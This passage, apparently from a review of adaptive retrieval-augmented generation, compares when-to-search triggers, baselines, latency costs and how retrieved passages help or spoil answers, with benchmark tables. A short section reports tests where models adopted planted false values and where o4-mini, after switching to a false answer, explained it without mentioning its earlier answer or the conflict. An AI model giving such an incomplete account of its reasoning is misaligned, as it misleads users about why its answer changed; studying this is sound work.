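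The evidence for the second check is better, because adding it to the first raised accuracy by 5.1 points in what appears to be the same program. But it also added almost two searches per question, and Min and colleagues did not test whether the same number of searches after randomly chosen sentences would have helped as much. More searching seemed to help. When they raised the co-occurrence threshold from 1 to 20, the program made 3.2 searches per question and accuracy reached 34.3%.

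The system's behaviour also varied between runs. A repeat with the default settings scored 31.5% instead of 32.7%. On HotpotQA, accuracy hardly changed, but the system made 2.7 searches per question instead of 4.5.

### Long answers and biomedical questions

On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need long answers, Min and colleagues used two main scores. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording follows a reference answer. The second score, DR, combines it with Disambig-F1, which measures whether the response correctly answers each reading of the question:

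DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

QuCo-RAG had the highest ROUGE-L and DR with OLMo-2-7B. Min and colleagues don't list Disambig-F1 separately, but it equals DR² / ROUGE-L.

| Method | ROUGE-L | DR | Implied Disambig-F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 21.9 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 0 |
| One search | 22.7 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 1.00 |
| ETC | 22.8 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 2.92 |
| QuCo-RAG | 28.9 | 28.5 | 28.1 | 1.72 |

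A single search apparently gave more correct answers than QuCo-RAG, which led because its wording was closer to the reference. A third score replaces Disambig-F1 with a correctness grade from GPT-4o. QuCo-RAG also leads on this score, 23.3 to 21.8, but the same calculation gives it a lower correctness grade than a single search (18.8 against 20.9). The test therefore gives little support for using the trigger on long answers.

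On PubMedQA's biomedical questions, QuCo-RAG answered 66.4% correctly with 0.93 searches per question. That is 11 points more than without search and three more than FLARE, which used about nine times as many tokens. Min and colleagues attribute FLARE's token use to low probabilities on technical terms. They left out the most natural comparison, a single search for every question, which would have used almost the same number of searches. Without it, the result shows that searching helps on PubMedQA but gives little evidence about whether the trigger does.

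### Models with undisclosed training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus in place of other models' data. With Qwen2.5-32B, QuCo-RAG scored 50.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 35.9% for the best alternative. Its lead was smaller on HotpotQA, at 41.6% against 38.6%. With Llama 3 8B, it led by 4.9 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks.

They also tested two commercial OpenAI models. Each cell gives exact match, then F1, in percent.

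| Method | GPT-4.1, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | GPT-5-chat, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5-chat, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 54.7 / 69.9 | 40.1 / 56.1 | 50.1 / 67.0 | 37.7 / 54.5 |
| One search | 60.0 / 72.6 | 38.8 / 54.2 | 51.0 / 70.1 | 42.9 / 58.6 |
| Built-in web search | 42.9 / 63.2 | 8.9 / 16.8 | 48.3 / 69.8 | 19.8 / 33.6 |
| QuCo-RAG | 64.6 / 74.8 | 48.2 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 73.3 | 48.4 / 62.6 |

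Min and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to overlap between large training corpora, which draw on many of the same websites and books. That is plausible, but the second check would work even without much overlap. It tests whether a claim has any support in a huge collection of text, and a claim with none is suspicious whichever model wrote it. The results therefore don't show that the OLMo-2 counts can be used to tell which facts GPT-5-chat has learned.

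The scores for web search are surprisingly low. Min and colleagues suggest that the web returned noisy results and that OpenAI had not optimized the models for complex searches. The scoring method probably explains part of the drop. With GPT-5-chat on 2WikiMultihopQA, web search lowered exact match by 1.8 points but raised F1 by 2.8, as one would expect if the answers became longer without becoming less accurate. In the same test, QuCo-RAG beat web search by 11.4 points on exact match but by only 3.5 on F1.

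On HotpotQA, exact match and F1 both fell sharply, so exact match alone can't explain the low scores. But F1 also penalizes long answers. If the reference is "Małgorzata Braunek", a correct 20-word sentence containing that name gets an F1 of only 0.18, close to GPT-4.1's average with web search. Wrong answers could produce the same average. Checking whether each response contained the reference would help distinguish long correct answers from wrong ones.

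### Popularity and other features of the question

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that introduced PopQA, proposed an outside signal that is older than FLARE and takes much less computation. The program searches only when a question's subject is unpopular, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, so it needs no draft and no access to the model's probabilities. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the 16 types of question, such as birthplace or director, because models find some types easier than others. For example, a model can often guess a country from a name.

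Popularity predicted GPT-3's closed-book accuracy moderately well, with a correlation of up to roughly 0.4. For the smallest model tested, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation was about 0.1. Larger models mostly gained knowledge of popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, compared with 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters.

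The best version of the popularity trigger answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined retrieved passages with background passages written by GPT-3, so the figure isn't comparable with the 51% that a perfect trigger would reach by choosing between memory alone and one retrieved paragraph. With BM25, GPT-3 searched on 40% of questions. Selective search cut the cost of using GPT-3 by as much as half, but cut running time on the open models by at most 9%. Small models gained little accuracy because they knew so few answers that the program searched almost every time.

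PopQA is an easy setting for this trigger because every question comes with a link to its subject's database entry. On another test set, EntityQuestions, the researchers dropped 18% of the questions because they could not match the subject's name to a single entry. On the rest, the trigger cut costs by 15% without losing accuracy. For a multi-hop question, the popularity of the named subject is a poor guide to how well known the second fact is. The Versace fashion house is famous, for example, but the answer to a question about it may concern an obscure relative of its founder.

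A trigger based on popularity also treats all facts about a subject alike, apart from the separate thresholds. Maekawa and colleagues (2024) instead base the decision to retrieve on the frequencies of both the entity and the relation in the question. They found that larger models recall rare entity-relation combinations poorly but can recall popular relations of less common entities. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often short word sequences occur in a training corpus and gives the average counts to a classifier that predicts errors.

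Marina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, broaden the approach to 27 features of the question, including its type, its complexity and the popularity of the entities it mentions. Across six question-answering test sets, they report similar accuracy to triggers based on the model's uncertainty, with much less computation.

None of these features depends on what the answering model writes, so two models with different knowledge get the same signal for the same question. Developers can adjust the threshold for each model, but this doesn't correct the ranking of questions. Training can correct the ranking. On PopQA, Labruna and colleagues found that Adapt-LLM, which learns from its own wrong answers when to request documents, did better than the same language model with a popularity threshold.

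## When selective search beats a fixed rule

A trigger can beat constant searching even if it is poor at identifying which questions need a search, because a rule that treats all questions alike might also beat constant searching. Dong and colleagues therefore compare a confidence trigger with the best such rule, first allowing both the same number of passages and then the same amount of time.

### Fairer baselines

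The usual baseline gives the model five or more passages for every question, which is often wasteful because most of the benefit can come from the first. With the small pool of TriviaQA passages, one passage raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54.1% to 77.7%, and five raised it to 84.1%. Reading one passage instead of five cuts the number of passages by 80% without any trigger. A large saving, such as the 70% to 90% fewer searches that Wang and colleagues report for TARG, is therefore weak evidence that a trigger selects the right questions.

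Always searching is an even weaker baseline when the passages do more harm than good, because a program could then beat it by never searching. Wikipedia passages were a net harm to Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, for example.

One fairer baseline is a fixed depth, which gives every question the same smaller number of passages. Another is a random mixture, which gives one number of passages to a randomly chosen share of the questions and another number to the rest. For example, a program that may read half a passage per question on average can read one passage for a random half of the questions and none for the rest. In the TriviaQA pool, this would score 65.9%, halfway between 54.1% and 77.7%, and a trigger with the same allowance has to score higher to beat it.

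### The experiment

Dong and colleagues ran this comparison in seven settings with about 2,000 questions each. The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of Bing users' search queries. The passages come from the small pool supplied with each question or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. In the table, rescue is the percentage of all questions on which five passages turned a wrong answer right, and harm is the percentage of all questions on which they turned a right answer wrong.

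| Questions and model | Source | No passages | One | Five | Rescue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Pool | 54.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Pool | 23.7 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| MS MARCO, 8B | Pool | 14.7 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1 | 52.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7 | 27.8 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
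| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The model first writes a closed-book answer of at most 24 tokens, and the average log-probability of those tokens is the confidence signal. The trigger has three options, which are to retrieve no passages, one passage or five. With one threshold, it chooses between two of these options, and with two thresholds, it chooses among all three. The simple rules use the same three options in the main comparison.

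The researchers capped both kinds of rule at an average of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 passages per question. They chose every rule and threshold on four fifths of the questions, scored it on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over 20 splits of the data. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeated the whole selection on resampled questions, so the intervals also reflect luck in choosing a threshold.

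### When a trigger beats a random mixture

Let D be the effect of searching on a question: 1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm, and 0 if the answer stays right or stays wrong. Let T be 1 if the trigger searches and 0 if it doesn't. Searching changes the result only where T is 1, so

accuracy with trigger = closed-book accuracy + mean(T × D)

A random mixture that searches on the same share of questions can expect the average effect on that share:

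accuracy with mixture = closed-book accuracy + mean(T) × mean(D)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the trigger's advantage:

mean(T × D) − mean(T) × mean(D) = Cov(T, D)

This is the covariance between being chosen for a search and gaining from it, which equals the share of questions searched multiplied by how much more those questions gain on average than all questions do.

In the TriviaQA pool, with a cap of an average of half a passage per question, the trigger read one passage for half of the questions and beat the random mixture by 7.5 points. The questions it chose must therefore have gained 15 points more than average from retrieval. Reading one passage for every question raised accuracy by 23.6 points, so the gain was about 39 points on the chosen half and would have been about 9 on the other half.

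A signal therefore has to predict the effect of a search, not just a wrong answer.

### The most that perfect selection can add

Now suppose there is no cap, so the program can afford to search on every question. Perfect selection gives a correct answer whenever the model is right either with or without the passages. Its accuracy can be written in two ways:

perfect selection = closed-book accuracy + rescue rate

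perfect selection = always-search accuracy + harm rate

The gap between perfect selection and never searching is the rescue rate, and the gap between perfect selection and always searching is the harm rate. The better of those two fixed rules is the one with the smaller gap, so

gain over the better fixed rule = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, perfect selection would score 54.1 + 14.7 = 68.8%, about 13 points above always reading five passages. This gap is in line with the harm rate of 13.2%. At a cap of two passages per question, the real trigger beat the best simple rule by 5.1 points. With the pool, perfect selection would score 54.1 + 33.7 = 87.8%, only 3.7 points above always reading five passages. At the same two-passage cap, the real trigger beat the best simple rule by 1.1 points.

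The pool leaves less to gain because its passages rarely do harm.

Average accuracy can hide how often retrieval corrects or spoils an answer. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B was about as accurate with five Wikipedia passages as with none, but the passages changed whether the answer was right on a quarter of the questions. Other studies report similarly flat averages for large models. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), search raised Gemma 4's score on 250 fusion-science questions from 34.7 to about 49, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that search often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on biomedical questions, while models with about 70 billion scored within one or two points of their closed-book results. The passages in these tests may have changed few answers, or they may have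 corrected about as many as they spoiled, and only in the second case could a trigger raise accuracy much.

### Three ways to gain

When searching was capped at an average of half a passage per question, the trigger beat the best simple rule in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Under the cap, the simple rule also has to leave many questions without a passage, and it chooses them at random. The trigger's gain therefore doesn't depend on avoiding harm from retrieval, and it can exceed the limit on the gain when searching is unrestricted. In the TriviaQA pool, the gain was 7.5 points, against a limit of 3.7.

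*When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with a much smaller model on multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, five paragraphs from the set supplied with each question raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 15.4% to 43.4%. When the model could use paragraphs for only half of the questions, it scored 32.7% with a trigger based on the lowest token confidence and 32.5% with one based on average entropy. Choosing half at random should give about 29.4%, though the paper reports 27.9%. Perfect selection reached 45.9%, so the triggers achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over the expected random score.

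**Avoiding harmful passages.** Once the cap allowed at least one passage per question, Dong and colleagues found substantial gains only with Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, the 8B model gained 4.9, 5.1 and 4.8 points at caps of one, two and three passages. At a cap of two, it skipped the search on 61% of questions. If it read five passages for each of the other 39%, which would nearly use up the cap, the covariance formula implies that passages raised accuracy by 14 or 15 points on those questions and would have lowered it by about 7 points on the 61%.

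The 32B model gained 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 1.0 on TriviaQA at a cap of two passages. The 8B model gained only 0.6 points on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, which could be due to chance. Perfect selection could have gained 14.3 points. Passages helped this model on average, so skipping a search meant losing some expected benefit, and the confidence signal was not accurate enough to make up for that loss.

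The model's confidence was little help in choosing between one passage and five. Dong and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that leaves out questions where the passages made no difference. It is the probability that the model was less confident on a randomly chosen rescue than on a randomly chosen harm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across the seven settings, it was 0.63 to 0.74 for going from no passages to one, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for going from one to five.

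The first result makes sense because a confident closed-book answer is usually right, so retrieving a passage can correct few errors and may make the answer worse. Once the model has read one passage, its answer depends partly on that passage. The model's confidence before reading is a weak predictor of whether the passage held the answer, which may explain the second result.

This matters most in the Natural Questions pool. At a cap of two passages, choosing perfectly between one passage and five would gain 8.8 points over the best simple rule, while choosing perfectly when to skip the search would gain 1.7. The trigger gained 0.2. Adding a second threshold did not significantly improve on the best single threshold in any of the seven settings.

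A fixed depth of two or three passages was also hard to beat in the pools. When the simple rules could use those depths, the trigger scored 1.3 points below them on TriviaQA at a cap of two passages and 2.1 points below them on Natural Questions at a cap of three. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trigger, which could still retrieve only zero, one or five passages. It might have done better with a choice between zero and three. On Wikipedia, the trigger kept its main gains even when the simple rules could use the extra depths.

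### Why recalibration leaves the decisions unchanged

Recalibration changed none of the decisions to search, although it made the confidence scores much more accurate. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.33 (with the raw scores rescaled to 0–1) to 0.06.

The decisions stayed the same because the recalibration preserves order. If f is a function that always increases, then

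s < t exactly when f(s) < f(t)

A threshold of t on the old scale therefore selects the same questions as a threshold of f(t) on the new one. To improve the decisions, developers need a signal that ranks the questions better.

This holds only if the rescaling applies to the final score. TARG's margin score instead transforms the gap at each token and then averages the results. Wang and colleagues state as a lemma that thresholding this score gives the same decisions as thresholding the average gap, which is true for one token but not in general. Suppose two drafts have two tokens each, and the gaps between the two highest raw scores are 0 and 7 in the first draft and 3 and 3 in the second. The first draft has the larger average gap (3.5 against 3), which suggests more confidence, but also the higher margin score (0.55 against 0.37), which suggests more doubt.

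Calibration matters when a rule uses the score as a probability. Suppose a correct answer is worth one unit, a search costs 0.10, and passages give the model a 66% chance of being right. The program should then search if

0.66 − p > 0.10, or p < 0.56

where p is the chance that the closed-book answer is right. These numbers roughly fit the 8B model with the Natural Questions pool, apart from the cost, which is invented. The raw score there had a calibration error of 0.65, while only 23.7% of the closed-book answers were right. If the score was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.88. The program would then rarely search, although passages would raise accuracy by 42 points.

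Even a threshold chosen from labelled questions won't give exactly the same search rate on new ones. Qian and colleagues chose thresholds that should have led to searches on half the questions. On HotpotQA, 66% of their combinations of trigger and data split exceeded that target. About half should do so by chance, and most triggers missed the target by only one to three percentage points on average. A stricter rule for one trigger lowered its search rate from 51.6% to 46.5% and its accuracy from 33.8% to 32.0%. That loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if the limit on searches is firm.

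### Paying for the closed-book draft

Counting passages leaves out the time the trigger spends on closed-book answers. Let d be the time for that draft, c the time to search, read the passages and answer, and s the share of questions on which the program skips the search. The average time per question is

d + (1 − s) × c

Always searching takes c. The trigger is faster if d + (1 − s) × c < c, which simplifies to

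s > d / c

This is the break-even skip rate. It assumes that skipped questions would have taken about as long as the others.

For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, a draft takes 107 milliseconds, and searching and answering with five passages takes 201. The program therefore saves time only if it skips the search on more than 107/201, or 53%, of questions. The trigger skipped 61% at a cap of two passages, so its average time was about 107 + 0.39 × 201 = 185 milliseconds. The break-even rate rises to 81% when the alternative is always reading one passage, which takes 132 milliseconds.

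Drafting is slow because these models spend most of their time writing tokens, at about 27 milliseconds each for the 8B model, while reading a few passages adds comparatively little. A short draft, such as TARG's 20 tokens, saves time only when the full answer is much longer. It would not help here, because the 8B model's closed-book answers to TriviaQA questions seem to average no more than about four tokens.

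The table shows the trigger's gain in accuracy points over the best simple rule, first with the same cap on passages and then with the same average time.

| Setting | Cap 0.5, same passages | Cap 0.5, same time | Cap 2, same passages | Cap 2, same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | +7.5 | −6.1 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | +5.4 | −16.2 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | +2.1 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
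| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

The gains from rationing retrieval in the pools disappear once drafting time is counted. In the TriviaQA pool, drafting takes 107 milliseconds per question, and reading a passage adds 146 for half of the questions. Triggered retrieval therefore averages 180 milliseconds and scores about 73.4%. Reading one passage for every question takes 146 milliseconds and scores 77.7%.

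The trigger keeps its advantage in three Wikipedia settings, where it skips most searches, but the 32B model's gain on Natural Questions depends heavily on how answers are scored. With at most two passages and before counting time, that gain falls from 3.5 points to 0.6 on exact match and 0.4 on F1, which penalize the longer answers this model wrote when it had passages. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA depends much less on the scoring, at 5.3 points on exact match and 4.9 on F1.

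These times come from running one question at a time on a single graphics card, with an index in its memory that returns five passages in 27 milliseconds. If a search took one second, as it might with a remote service, the break-even rate in the Wikipedia example would fall from 53% to about 9%. Rationing would then save time as well as passages. The same formula works for money if d and c are prices.

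### Deciding after the search

When searching is fast, a program could search every time and then decide whether to show the model the passages. This would save no searches, but it could avoid harmful passages without having the model draft an answer first. Dong and colleagues did not test such a system, but their comparison of signals makes it look plausible. With Wikipedia, the retriever's similarity score for the first passage separated rescues from harms with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, about as well as the model's confidence or better.

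*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) tested this kind of decision with Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-3-10B by measuring how well different signals predicted the change in answer quality from adding five passages. Simple statistics of the question's words were nearly useless, with correlations below 0.15. Retriever scores were only slightly better, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so the AUROC figures above may not hold for other retrievers and measures of benefit.

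The more practical method trains small add-ons to the answering model to predict its answer quality with and without the passages. The model processes both prompts but writes nothing before the decision. The predictions correlated with the real benefit at 0.35 to 0.61. In one test, Falcon answered using BM25 retrieval, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1. Compared with always using passages, the method raised the average grade from 0.477 to about 0.50 on Natural Questions and from 0.764 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, but made almost no difference on HotpotQA. Perfect selection would have reached 0.558 on Natural Questions, 0.821 on TriviaQA and 0.587 on HotpotQA.

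The best predictor compared the model's finished answers with and without passages. It shows how much information is available, but it requires the model to answer every question twice. Dado and colleagues also found that selection generally helped more with BM25 than with a stronger retriever. They attribute this to BM25 returning more distracting passages, so skipping retrieval avoids more harm.

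### How passages spoil known answers

The most damaging passages are often about the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer from a passage or say that it didn't contain the answer. They measured how distracting an answerless passage was by the probability that a model answered anyway.

Among passages that didn't contain the answer, those near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a second ranking step, which usually improves search results, made the top ones even more distracting. A better retriever finds the answer more often, but when it fails, its results look more convincing.

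Distracting passages can mislead a model even when it also has the right one. On Natural Questions, adding a highly distracting passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models, including one with 70 billion parameters. In one example, a passage correctly linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another mentioned, as a popular misconception, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

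Models can also replace a correct answer with a false one from a document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this by planting false values in documents about drug doses, sports records and other facts. When a model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models were more likely to switch when their first answer had a low probability. A confidence trigger therefore searches on the questions where the model is most easily misled. But the model's answers from memory are also less often right on those questions, so there are fewer correct answers for a false document to replace.

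The model may not indicate that its answer has changed. In *FutureBench* (2026), o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's nominee for health secretary, then switched to Julian Castro after reading a false passage. The researchers picked 31 other cases in which the model had switched and asked it to explain its answer. It gave the false answer again in 27 of them, and its responses did not mention the earlier answer or any conflict. Because the researchers selected only cases with a switch, the result doesn't show how often switching happens.

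Even unrelated text can weaken a correct answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the raw score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1. They traced part of the effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. These heads shifted some of their attention to the unrelated sentence and contributed less to the right answer. Preventing about ten heads from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

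An irrelevant passage seems to hurt accuracy less than a convincing distractor does. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model given only an irrelevant passage scored 3.2 points below its closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions and 1.5 points below it on SQuAD. Prompt length may also reduce accuracy. In the experiments in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), accuracy fell as the prompt grew, even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text.

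Some of the harm from retrieval comes from the instructions given to the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved text. It did about six points worse with ordinary search results than with none, because it followed that instruction even when the search failed. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given passages. A developer could avoid this error without an uncertainty trigger by letting the model fall back on memory.

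Qian and colleagues also told their model to use only the passages, which may have raised the measured harm rates. When they checked 60 apparent harms by hand, 52 were real. Most involved a faulty comparison or a switch to another person or thing in the passages, and the annotators usually blamed the model's use of the evidence rather than the search results.

### Checking a new system

A builder can find out whether a trigger is worth having from a sample of questions with known answers:

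1. Run the model with no passages and with one, two, three and five. If a small fixed depth is nearly as good as five, use it as the baseline.
2. Count the rescues and harms. If the program can afford to search every time, the smaller rate is the most that choosing when to search can add.
3. Choose a threshold on some of the questions and test it on the rest. Compare it with searching on the same number of questions at random, as well as with the best fixed depth.
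4. Time the draft and the full search, then compare d/c with the share of searches the trigger skips.

The sample needs to be fairly large. With 400 questions, a harm rate of 13% has a margin of error of about three points. Dong and colleagues simulated pilots of this size and used each one to pick the fastest rule whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed rule. In the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, where reading five passages was clearly best, at least 98% of pilots led to the same choice as the full data. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, only 17% did, and 56% led to a rule that lost more than one point on the remaining questions. Requiring stronger evidence that a rule was accurate enough cut that 56% to 10%.

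Small samples also make a trigger look better than it is. In the same Wikipedia setting, a single-threshold trigger was 2.6 points more accurate on the 120 questions used to choose it than on new ones. With 960 questions, the difference fell to 0.5 points.

The main results cover short factual answers, and the accuracy figures don't measure how searching can harm a model's ability to decline unanswerable questions. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) offers a little evidence from longer answers to mental-health questions. On questions designed to provoke unsafe responses, always searching increased the failure rate. A selective system searched on 7.5% of these questions and failed no more often than the closed-book model, but it had no advantage over never searching on this test.

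Dong and colleagues also used the models as released, but training can change how a model handles bad passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. On TriviaQA questions where none of the passages helped, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, and it did not fall when a relevant passage was present. A trigger would prevent fewer errors in a model trained this way, because bad passages mislead it less often.

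## Repeated search decisions in reasoning models

In the last section's experiments, a program decided once per question whether to search, before the model gave a short answer. Reasoning models work through a problem for thousands of tokens before they answer, and many can search several times along the way. Uncertainty may arise only partway through, as it can on multi-hop questions. After the first search, the model has retrieved documents in its prompt, so its confidence no longer reflects its memory alone.

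### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Unlike FLARE and DRAGIN, REALM-RETRIEVE, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, can work from the model's text alone. It runs this loop:

1. A small classifier divides the reasoning into steps. A step ends where the model completes one inference and turns to a new question or strategy, after 127 tokens on average.
2. The program computes an uncertainty score for the step.
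3. Another small model, the policy, reads the question, the step, the score and the history of earlier searches. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program searches if that number exceeds 0.65.
4. If the program searches, a query generator turns the step into a query. The program retrieves five passages, keeps the most relevant sentences, adds them to the prompt and has the model continue.

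The uncertainty score is a weighted sum of three signals:

score = 0.40 × doubt + 0.35 × entity entropy + 0.25 × disagreement

To measure doubt, the program asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its current conclusion is correct. The paper mentions only dividing this rating by 100, but the program must also subtract the result from one, because a worked example treats 0.31 as low uncertainty.

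Entity entropy is calculated from the document collection. For each name in the step, the program searches for "What is [name]?", turns the retrieval scores into a probability p, and adds up −p log p over the names. The developers want a high value for names that the collection covers sparsely or ambiguously. But −p log p peaks at p = 0.37 and is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so a name with a very low probability would add almost nothing.

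For disagreement, the program samples three continuations at important steps, which it recognizes by words such as "therefore", and measures how much they differ.

One example question asks who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year 1989 with a doubt of 0.31, and the program did not search. When the model named *Driving Miss Daisy*, doubt was 0.68 and entity entropy 0.81, which already gives a score of 0.56 before disagreement adds anything. The program searched there and once more for the director, while a system that searched after every sentence made four searches. (*Driving Miss Daisy* won the award for films of 1989, at a ceremony in March 1990. The film that won during 1989 was *Rain Man*, so the question has two defensible answers, and the score gives no sign of that.)

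The developers trained the policy and the query generator by reinforcement learning and left the reasoning model unchanged. The reward was

F1 − λ₁ × number of searches − λ₂ × search time

λ₁ was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. Ignoring the time a search takes, a search had to raise F1 by more than 0.5 to be worthwhile at the start of training, and by more than 0.1 at the end.

The table shows results on the multi-hop question set MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025. Search-R1 uses a model that was itself trained to search.

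| Method | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One search | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-RETRIEVE | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

REALM-RETRIEVE led Search-R1 by smaller margins on HotpotQA (2.6 points) and 2WikiMultihopQA (2.3 points). Its lead over IRCoT on MuSiQue grew from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop questions, which is consistent with good timing mattering more in longer chains.

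The developers also ran the test that was missing for FLARE. They replaced the uncertainty score with a random one while keeping the system at 1.8 searches per question, and F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7. This is good evidence that the score helps pick the right moments to search, though the gap may overstate its value if they trained the policy on real scores and then fed it random ones. Removing doubt from the score lowered F1 by 2.8 points, removing entity entropy lowered it by 2.1, and removing disagreement lowered it by 0.9.

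Scoring adds about 8% to the computation for reasoning, and training the policy took about 20,000 examples. The system is fast partly because it predicts the next query and fetches the results in advance, which worked 37% of the time. The reported times imply about 680 tokens per second, which seems too fast for a single request to a model of this size, so the ratios between methods are probably more reliable than the times themselves. With OpenAI's o1, the program could not interrupt the reasoning to get a rating, so a small model estimated uncertainty from the text instead, with an F1 of 68.9.

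The developers examined 847 questions that the system got wrong. In 43% of them, the collection lacked the necessary information. In 31%, the program searched while the model was still exploring approaches, and the results made the model settle on one too early. Bad queries accounted for the remaining 26%.

### Reading confidence after a search

Uncertainty is harder to interpret once the prompt contains retrieved text. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that their score correlated at 0.72 with the benefit of a search overall, and at 0.68 when the program had already searched once. The correlation was weaker after three or more searches, though only 4.7% of MuSiQue questions reached that point.

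A model can give a name high probability because a retrieved passage contains it, even if the passage is wrong, so high confidence may show only that the answer agrees with the passage. FLARE avoids this by drafting each new sentence without the retrieved passages. A reasoning model can't do this as easily, because its later steps build on what it found earlier.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step also does not determine how likely the whole chain is to be right. Suppose an answer depends on two steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. Both are right 64% of the time if their errors are independent, 80% if the errors always occur together, and 60% if they never do. Lin and colleagues make this point about agents, models that plan and use tools over many steps. In their tests, with up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used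 only the step number.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) examined text that models wrote from supplied documents, comparing entropy in responses supported by the documents with entropy in unsupported, "hallucinated" ones. For long answers and summaries, the highest entropy in a response barely distinguished the two groups.

Their explanation starts with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. If a passage mentions the "Androscoggin Bank Colisée" and the model has just written "Androscoggin Bank", an induction head attends to the word that followed it in the passage and makes "Colisée" more likely. When the researchers disabled the five strongest induction heads on correct answers, entropy rose more than when they disabled five random heads, which indicates that copying makes the model more certain.

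But the same heads seem to activate "entropy neurons" in the model's last layer. These neurons shrink the differences between the raw scores of all possible tokens and so spread probability more evenly among them. Disabling the neurons lowered entropy. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that a correct answer copied from a passage can therefore look uncertain.

The experiments support each step in this account, but they do not establish how large the effect is. Disabling the induction heads raised entropy overall, so the heads' direct effect in lowering entropy outweighs the neurons' effect in raising it. It remains unclear how much of the overlap between grounded and hallucinated text comes from the neurons.

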